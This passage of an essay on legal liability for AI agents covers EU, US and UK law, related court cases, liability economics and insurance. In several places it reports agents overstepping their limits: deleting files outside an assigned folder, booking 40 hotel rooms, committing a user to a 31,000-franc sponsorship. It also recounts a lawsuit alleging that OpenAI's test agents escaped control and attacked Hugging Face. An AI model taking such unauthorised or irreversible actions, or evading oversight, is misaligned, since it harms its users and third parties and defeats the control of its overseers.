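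Article 15 prevents companies from using a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. A $120 cap would therefore have no effect on a claim that the directive covers. However, many of the losses that agents cause fall outside the directive.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent wipes a family's photographs | Yes. It covers destroyed or corrupted data that people don't use for work. |
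| An agent wipes a professional photographer's client files | No. The photographer uses the data for work. |
| An agent turns off a home's heating, and a frozen pipe bursts | Yes. It covers damage to property, except property used only for work. |
| An agent reserves 40 hotel rooms | No. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss. |
| An agent leaks a novel | No. Nobody destroyed or corrupted the file. |

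The directive also covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company whose database an agent erased has no claim under it.

If the sister lived in the EU, she could claim her $8,000 from the provider because her family history research is personal. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect. An agent that deletes files outside its assigned folder could well be defective. But courts also consider a product's presentation and instructions, so the provider could point to warnings that agents make mistakes. Although these warnings can't exclude liability, they could lower the level of safety that a court expects.

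Several rules would make her claim easier. If she shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of what the agent did. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The court must then presume that it exists, although the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The provider also can't avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, if it controlled that update. This rule would apply to an approval prompt that worked at release but was broken by the provider's update six months later.

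Under the directive, an operator's failure to supervise can also reduce the operator's own compensation, but not what the provider owes other people. If a defect and the designer's carelessness together caused the deletion, the provider must still compensate the sister in full. If the designer lost his own family photographs, a court could reduce his compensation because of his carelessness.

After paying the sister, the provider might still enforce its indemnity against the designer. Article 15 bars terms that limit liability "in relation to the injured person", who here is the sister. On that wording, the designer would need another ground for refusing to pay, such as national law on unfair terms.

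A provider has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries can remove this defence in some circumstances. The directive also excludes free, open-source software that people develop outside commercial activity. The 1985 directive still covers products that were on the market before 9 December. Providers update agents constantly, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

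The UK has no equivalent. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to cover AI mainly when it is part of a physical product, according to the taskforce's statement. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether that should change.

### When software makes the contract

The hotel user also has a contract with the hotel, and in the United States it probably binds her. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is any program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can make a contract for the people they represent "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*. Her agent and the hotel's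 booking system can therefore commit her to 40 rooms while she is asleep. By the same logic, an agent that clicks "I agree" on a website may commit its operator to the site's terms.

UETA also lets a person cancel the effect of an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, as set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. If she typed 40 instead of 4 on the hotel's website and the site gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel the booking, provided she told the hotel promptly and had not benefited from it.

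This rule fits her case badly, because her own agent made the error. She could argue that if the law treats the agent's booking as hers, it should treat the agent's mistake as hers too. That seems fair, but the rule refers to an error "made by the individual", and a court might take those words literally. She would also lose if the hotel's website showed a confirmation page before taking payment, even though only her agent saw it. Using one of the 40 rooms might also end her right to cancel.

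She could also rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes releases people from a contract if the other side knew they had made one. *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case from Singapore, shows how hard this can be when both sides use software. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, which Quoine reversed. The Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse them. As Solicitors Journal explains, most of the judges looked at what the programmer of the trading software knew when he wrote it, and he hadn't known then that anyone would trade by mistake.

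That approach worked because the software always followed its programmer's rules. Nobody at an AI company decides in advance how many hotel rooms an agent will book, so a court would have to find some other person whose knowledge counts. In practice, the user's best chance is to phone the hotel straight away and ask a person to cancel the booking.

### "The AI did it" is not a defence in California

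California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the designer nor the provider can therefore use the defense that the agent deleted the files on its own.

The law bars a defence that hardly anybody had used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no examples of defendants succeeding with it, but supporters wanted to rule it out before companies began to rely on it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified this point, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, a later analysis of the bill.

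AB 316 leaves open who is liable. A plaintiff still has to prove every part of her case, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was at fault. The designer could say that he restricted the agent to one folder and a faulty update removed the restriction, and the provider could respond that the designer had given the agent administrator access to a server he had never checked.

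Suppose a jury finds the designer 25% at fault and the provider 75%. Their shares of the sister's $8,000 would be:

designer: 25% × $8,000 = $2,000

provider: 75% × $8,000 = $6,000

An indemnity could then require the designer to reimburse the provider's $6,000, so he would pay the full amount despite the jury's finding. AB 316 doesn't prevent this, because a provider relying on an indemnity isn't arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The designer would have to challenge the indemnity, for example by arguing that it doesn't clearly cover the provider's own negligence.

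He may therefore have a better defence against the sister than against his provider. If she sues, AB 316 lets him argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, but a contract like Docker's makes him responsible even for actions that nobody could have foreseen.

### What courts have decided so far

No court has ruled on whether a company can enforce a term that makes an operator responsible for an AI agent's autonomous actions. Solicitors Journal found no case directly on who is liable when an agent causes a loss, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes the question as unsettled in the United States. The low caps may be part of the reason, because they discourage people from suing. Courts have decided some related cases, mostly about chatbots.

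The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He booked flights for $1,630.36, and Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

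Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 he should have paid, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

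Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A consumer could use similar reasoning against a provider that advertises an agent as a way to save time and then expects her to check everything the agent does. But Moffatt was a customer of the company running the chatbot, whereas in a dispute over an agent disclaimer, the user runs the software and its supplier wants her to bear the loss.

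The case also leaves open whether a contract term could protect a company in Air Canada's position. Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers found that the airline hadn't proved a contractual defence.

The most important decision on agents so far concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026, a judge ordered a temporary halt because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

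The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when someone sends the assistant to Amazon, "the user", not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

Like a disclaimer, this treats an agent's action as the user's own. But the judges were interpreting a law against hacking and didn't ask whether the user could have controlled the agent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading the ruling as protection for AI providers from contract or negligence claims. Bristows' *Agentic AI* adds that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant in other situations.

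The ruling could still create legal risk for users. Amazon may now have to rely on its terms of service to keep agents out, and its customers have accepted those terms. If a court followed the same reasoning in a contract case, a customer whose agent violated the terms could be the one in breach.

Courts also disagree about whether AI is a product, which matters because strict liability usually applies only to products. An American court treated a Character Technologies chatbot as a product and allowed product liability claims to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. This early ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective.

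The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took the opposite view and treated a chatbot's output as a service. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) describes the case, in which the chatbot invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, and even promised the user compensation. The user lost. The American approach is more useful to an operator, because she could sue over a faulty agent without having to show exactly what its developer did wrong.

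### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In the largest case about agents so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it had no customer to hold responsible under its terms.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state law against unfair and deceptive business practices and against public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the whole community. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring while it ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He argues that OpenAI's testing is also a public nuisance because it puts at risk anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

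The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the company will find it hard to argue that the July attack was a surprise. AB 316 would probably also prevent it from blaming the agents' autonomy.

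Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Those steps may persuade a judge to order fewer changes, but other labs' problems don't show that OpenAI took enough care with its own tests.

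The case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. Bonta was still explaining his reasons for suing in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A ruling could establish how much supervision a company owes the public when it runs thousands of agents at once. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face might have to bring its own claim to recover what the attack cost it.

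## Who should bear the loss when oversight was not possible?

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts that when Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

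Heyneman couldn't have interrupted a negotiation while he was asleep, but he had given the agent the job. The developer had made it able to agree to a five-figure payment without asking him. Existing law only partly settles such cases, so lawyers, economists and philosophers still disagree about who should pay.

### The case for making the operator pay

If Heyneman had sent a human assistant to Davos, he would have expected to answer for the deals the assistant made. Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that people shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense. If courts applied those rules unchanged, anyone could escape them by delegating to software. Ayres and Balkin would instead judge the people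 behind the software by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

The operator also benefits when the agent does well, and she knows things about the task that the provider doesn't. Heyneman, for example, knew he couldn't afford 24,000 francs. Excusing everyone who couldn't supervise could also reward people for not trying. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the risk that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. An operator could start fifty agents instead of one, then point out that nobody can watch fifty.

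Ignorance is becoming a weaker excuse too. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a deployer now knows, or ought to know, that agents can exceed their instructions and do irreversible harm, because enough such incidents have been published. That standard is fair to a company with a technology department but less fair to someone who has never read an incident report. Providers have read far more of these reports than either.

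Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, go further and recommend strict liability, under which a firm would pay even if it had been careful. They think words such as "learn", "decide" and "comply" lead organisations to treat an agent as something that can take responsibility, when only people can. They would assign responsibility "entirely to the humans who configure the operational parameters", so that firms could not use an agent's autonomy to avoid liability. Akidau and Millstone work for Redpanda, which sells software for controlling agents and could gain customers from such a rule.

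Their proposal is less favourable to providers than it looks, because the provider also configures the agent. The operator chooses its task and permissions, while the provider sets the defaults and the automated checks. Ayres and Balkin likewise expect designers to test their systems, and they say a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. Neither argument supports a disclaimer that makes the operator bear the whole loss.

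The main objection to making an operator pay for harm she can't prevent is that it won't make her more careful. All she can do is use agents less. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that owners who bear full liability would control their agents tightly, which would limit what the agents can do.

Using agents less may be the right response, though. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) compared how the two rules affect accident losses, taking into account the benefits people get from an activity. A person who pays only when she is careless has no reason to consider how often she does something risky, as long as she is careful each time. Having to pay for every accident gives her a reason to consider it. An office that lets an agent reorganise its clients' live database every night might then decide that once a week is enough, which would cut the risky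 runs from 365 a year to 52.

To make that decision well, she would need to know how often the agent fails, but a new customer can only guess. If she guesses too high, she gives up a useful tool, and if too low, she takes risks and her clients bear the losses.

### The case for making the provider pay

Providers know much more about failure rates than operators do, and they choose the design. They can also spread the cost. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that an injury could overwhelm the person who suffered it, while the manufacturer could insure against the risk and distribute the cost among its customers. A $31,000 loss could ruin a freelancer, but it comes to 31 cents each when spread over 100,000 subscribers.

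Liability also gives companies a financial reason to design safer products. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports this argument from legal scholars including Sharkey and Gordon-Tapiero, and describes two grounds for suing, defective product design and unjust enrichment. In an unjust enrichment case, a court makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at other people's expense.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which applies lessons from nuclear power to AI, argues that developers should bear more of the liability when operators are less able to limit harm. This happens as a model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator does. The paper is about catastrophes, but its reasoning also applies to an agent that works unattended on someone's accounts.

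The provider's case is weakest when its own design prevented supervision. Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a job. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's design stops the user from observing those sub-agents, the user's failure to step in can't relieve the developer of responsibility, because the design made that failure predictable.

A provider can't see the circumstances of every use. The same agent may sort one operator's holiday photographs and another's medical records, and most operators wouldn't want the provider to inspect their files to find out which. If the provider always paid for the loss, an operator would have little reason to back up a year's work before giving it to an agent.

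In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule that meets this objection, which they call "manufacturer residual liability". An operator who fails to take reasonable care pays for the harm she causes. A careless victim bears some or all of his own loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if no one can prove a defect.

Under this rule, an operator can avoid liability by taking care, but a manufacturer can only reduce what it pays by making its machines safer. It therefore keeps spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. It also has a reason to build good records into the product, since it doesn't have to pay if it can show that the operator was careless. Those records could help honest operators as well, but letting the manufacturer control the evidence is risky. Yao suggests that if logs are missing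 or self-serving, courts should draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging.

The rule may lead careful operators to use their machines too much, because they pay nothing for accidents. Guerra and colleagues answer that a manufacturer can measure use and charge for the risk that use creates, as a car insurer might charge by the mile. AI companies could do this fairly easily, because many of them already bill businesses by usage.

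Guerra and colleagues designed the rule for robots whose human operator keeps some control, even if she only maintains the machine and responds to its warnings. They exclude robots that need no human at all. Most AI agents fit this description because someone still sets their task and permissions. Deciding what counts as care is harder. If courts expected operators to read every action, almost every operator would count as careless and the provider would almost never pay.

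### Dividing the loss according to control

Courts can also divide a loss between the people who contributed to it. A victim who was 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence, but nothing under the older rule of contributory negligence.

Other rules determine how much each defendant pays when there are several. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from any one of them. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a rich defendant who was 1% at fault may then have to pay everything, even if a poor defendant was 98% at fault. They also describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases about important automated decisions.

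Shared fault needs a way to work out the shares. Yao would use the agent's log to answer four questions about the step that caused the harm:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Was it high-risk, for example irreversible or legally binding, and taken without confirmation?

If the harmful step was a way of pursuing the user's goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent pursued an aim nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's business to do something else. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable.

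The sponsorship was a way to get Heyneman into Davos, so it belongs with the contractor cases. A general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment. The developer may therefore be liable if it provided no spending cap or confirmation step, but Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts. Yao treats autonomous mode similarly. A user who turns it on after a clear, specific warning takes on more of the fault, but she hasn't agreed to every possible harm, such as the agent inventing accusations about her competitors when she only authorised it to send replies.

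Who should bear the loss depends largely on whether agents are compared to employees or to contractors. An employer normally answers for an employee's mistakes at work, as the CMA's guidance for British businesses assumes, while a contractor's customer normally doesn't. Agents resemble contractors in choosing their own methods. But unlike a contractor, an agent has no money of its own and can't buy insurance, so Yao has to make the developer pay instead. That is reasonable when the developer could have added a confirmation step, but less so when the operator declined to use one.

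Juries may not assign fault according to control as closely as Yao hopes. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told participants that the system couldn't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, rather than to the company that deployed the system, in 27% to 73% of the instances where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

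The range is too wide to show how common the problem is, but it does suggest that an operator could pay for part of a fault that jurors first attributed to the machine. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims better than it protects operators, because a careless operator with good insurance might have to pay a bankrupt developer's share.

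### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a vehicle and able to take control of it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives during that time, including dangerous or careless driving.

Responsibility for the driving moves to a registered body, the authorised self-driving entity, which regulators can penalise if the car breaks traffic rules. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that the user doesn't have to watch the road. She must still be fit to drive, awake and in the driving seat, and she can't use her phone. She is also still responsible for things she can control, such as insurance, seatbelts for children and a secure load.

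If the car asks her to take over, her protection lasts until a set transition period ends. She also loses it if she deliberately tampers with the car to make the feature work where it isn't authorised. The protection covers only criminal offences. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, insurers compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself.

Drivers may have to wait for this protection. The section defining a user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and in September 2026 Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still described full implementation as yet to come.

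To use the same approach for AI agents, lawmakers would have to decide when "the system is driving". For cars, the test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that each authorisation must specify those places and circumstances, and how to turn the feature on and off.

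An agent could count as driving if a regulator had approved it to do a particular task unattended, the operator had turned on that mode for that task, and the agent had not handed a decision back to her with reasonable time to respond. The provider would then be responsible for how the agent did the task. The operator would still be responsible for choosing a suitable task, keeping backups and leaving the safeguards on.

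Suppose a regulator had approved Heyneman's agent to arrange meetings but not to spend money. The agent would have exceeded that approval on its own, so the provider would be responsible for the sponsorship. If Heyneman had disabled a spending block so the agent could negotiate, he would have lost his protection, just as a driver would if she tampered with her car.

Agents that work overnight need a different arrangement because nobody is awake to take over. The British Act has a separate category for vehicles with no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must oversee these vehicles, which includes tracking, maintaining and insuring them. A consumer couldn't do the equivalent for an agent, but the agent's provider or a specialist company could.

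Approving agents would be harder than approving cars. Driving is one activity with a familiar standard, the careful and competent human driver, while agents do thousands of different jobs and their software changes constantly. A regulator would do better to start with a few common tasks, such as buying things or sending email, than to approve agents in general.

The Act's marketing rules would be easier to copy. A business can't promote a driver-assistance system in a way that could make people think they needn't pay attention to the road. Under a similar rule, an AI company that advertised an agent as safe to leave unattended would have to accept responsibility for it. Otherwise, the company would have to tell customers plainly that they must supervise the agent.

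### Who can prevent a $10,000 harm most cheaply?

Economists often judge liability rules by the total cost of injuries and their prevention, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* describes the aim as minimizing that total. No single answer to who should bear the loss is always best by this standard.

Suppose a small company runs an agent on its clients' databases. Each year, the agent has a 10% chance of destroying data worth $100,000, so the expected harm is $10,000. The company can spend $600 a year to restrict the agent's access, which halves the chance. The provider can spend $2,000 a year per customer of this kind to improve its automated check, which cuts the chance by four-fifths. The two precautions work independently.

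| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Operator restricts access | $600 | $5,000 | $5,600 |
| Provider improves the check | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Both | $2,600 | $1,000 | $3,600 |

This example assumes that each side does whatever is cheapest for itself and that they don't negotiate. If the operator pays for all harm, she restricts access and the provider does nothing, for a total cost of $5,600. If the provider pays for all harm, it improves the check and the operator does nothing, for a total of $4,000. Under the rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, the operator restricts access to avoid being careless, and the provider improves the check because it has to pay for the accidents that remain, for a total of $3,600.

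The answer depends on which precautions are available. The next table compares this case with two others. In the first, the agent needs broad access, so the operator's only precaution is to have staff review its actions, which costs $3,000 and halves the harm. In the second, the danger depends on facts that only the operator knows, so the provider's $2,000 improvement prevents only a tenth of the harm.

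| Situation | Operator pays | Provider pays | Careless operator pays, otherwise provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have good precautions | $5,600 | $4,000 | $3,600 |
| Operator can only review actions | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Provider's check barely helps | $5,600 | $10,000 | $5,600 |

When the operator can only review actions, making her pay costs twice as much as making the provider pay. The $4,000 figure in the last column assumes that courts don't treat failing to review everything as carelessness. When the provider's check barely helps, making the operator pay is much cheaper, and a disclaimer would do no harm by this measure.

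The combined rule does at least as well as the others in all three cases, but it requires someone to decide whether the operator was careless. In the first case, it saves $400 a year compared with always making the provider pay. With both precautions, the chance of an accident is 1% a year, so the saving would disappear if arguing about carelessness added $40,000 to the cost of each accident. For small claims, a simple rule may be better.

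A bank could get the best result under any of these rules by negotiating. If it had to pay for all harm, it would give the provider $2,000 for a check that saved it $4,000. A small company usually can't buy a better check separately, and it can't easily verify that the check works.

The example also tests the argument that operators should sometimes use agents less. Suppose the agent is worth $5,000 a year to the company. If the company has to pay for all harm, its cost is $5,600, so it stops using the agent. With both precautions, the cost would be only $3,600, so abandoning the agent loses a net benefit of $1,400 overall.

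Suppose the agent is worth only $3,000 to the company. Under the combined rule, the company spends $600 on restricting access and keeps using the agent, although the full cost is $3,600. If the provider adds its own $3,000 in costs to the price, the company has to pay the full amount and stops using the agent. So using the agent less is the right response when the price reflects the risk that remains after both sides take sensible precautions.

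Who should bear the loss also depends on who can pay for it. A company with only $5,000 can't lose more than that, however much data its agent destroys. Restricting access would cut its chance of losing the $5,000 from 10% to 5%, which is worth $250 a year, so it wouldn't spend $600 to do it. The client would bear nearly all of any loss. Kolt suggests allocating liability based on who can prevent harm and who has the resources to put it right, and here those could be different companies.

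Shavell's analysis and these totals both leave out the cost of lawsuits, people's fear of large losses and fairness between rich and poor. A $100,000 loss is an ordinary expense for a large provider but could close a small client's business, which is a reason to favour making the provider pay even when the totals are close.

### Is anyone responsible when everyone was careful?

Sometimes both sides take every sensible precaution and the agent still causes harm. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines like this create a "responsibility gap". *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) summarises the problem: the manufacturer didn't program the particular action and couldn't foresee it, and the user didn't direct it, so there may be nobody to hold responsible.

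The argument is persuasive if responsibility requires control over the particular act, or at least the ability to foresee it. Baum and colleagues reject that requirement because they base the duty to explain on earlier chances to take precautions. Since the operator and the provider can both be fully responsible, Baum and colleagues expect many responsible parties rather than none, and think the practical problem is deciding who has to explain first.

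Ayres and Balkin reach a similar conclusion from legal reasoning. They see the machine as a technology that some people use in ways that affect others, so the responsible party is always a person or company that designed, offered or used it.

These replies deal with explanation and legal responsibility better than with blame. If the translator and her provider both did everything they reasonably could, it would be unfair to blame either for the leaked novel. Matthias is right that something is then missing, and an explanation may be little comfort to the novelist.

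But someone still bears the loss when nobody can be blamed for it. If nobody else has to pay, the novelist does, although he had the least control of anyone. The lack of blame is therefore a better reason to find ways to compensate victims regardless of blame than to leave the loss with him.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Motor insurance already pays many victims without a long dispute about the driver, and insurance could do the same for people harmed by AI agents. *The Agent Economy* considers requiring every agent to carry liability insurance. It also suggests that agents could post cryptocurrency as collateral to compensate victims if something went wrong. It recommends relying on the agent's human owner at first and moving gradually to insurance and collateral. Collateral pays quickly but only up to its value, so a $5,000 deposit would leave $95,000 of a $100,000 loss uncovered.

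Insurance would cover more of these losses if insurers could price the risk. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li writes that pricing is difficult because agents often don't record enough to show what they did and why, and because the same agent can behave differently when given the same task. His examples include an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person.

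In the database example, the expected harm is $1,000 a year with both precautions and $10,000 without them. An insurer that can't tell which customers take precautions has to charge careful ones too much or refuse to cover anybody. An insurer that can inspect permissions and reliable logs could offer a discount of up to $9,000, which would give a small company a much stronger reason to spend $600.

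An operator's existing insurance may not cover what her agents do. A policy for data breaches may not pay for a mistaken purchase, and one for professional errors may not cover something that software did without approval. Before giving an agent access to clients' data, an operator should ask her insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers autonomous actions and whether it has any exclusions for AI.

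Consumers are unlikely to buy a separate insurance policy for a $20 subscription. A compensation fund paid for by providers would suit them better. If a service had ten million subscribers and 1,000 of them lost $10,000 each in a given year, full compensation would cost $10 million, or $1 per subscriber, plus the cost of handling claims.

A fund that paid every claim in full would give people less reason to be careful. It could make users bear the first few hundred dollars of each loss, and recover money from anyone who had been reckless. Providers with more claims should also pay more into the fund, since a flat charge would make safe companies subsidise dangerous ones.

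The fund would also collect details of thousands of failures that individual users see only once. Under Britain's vehicle law, special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, without assigning blame. Investigators with access to the fund's claims could do the same for agents and publish their findings, so that operators and insurers no longer had to guess how often agents fail.
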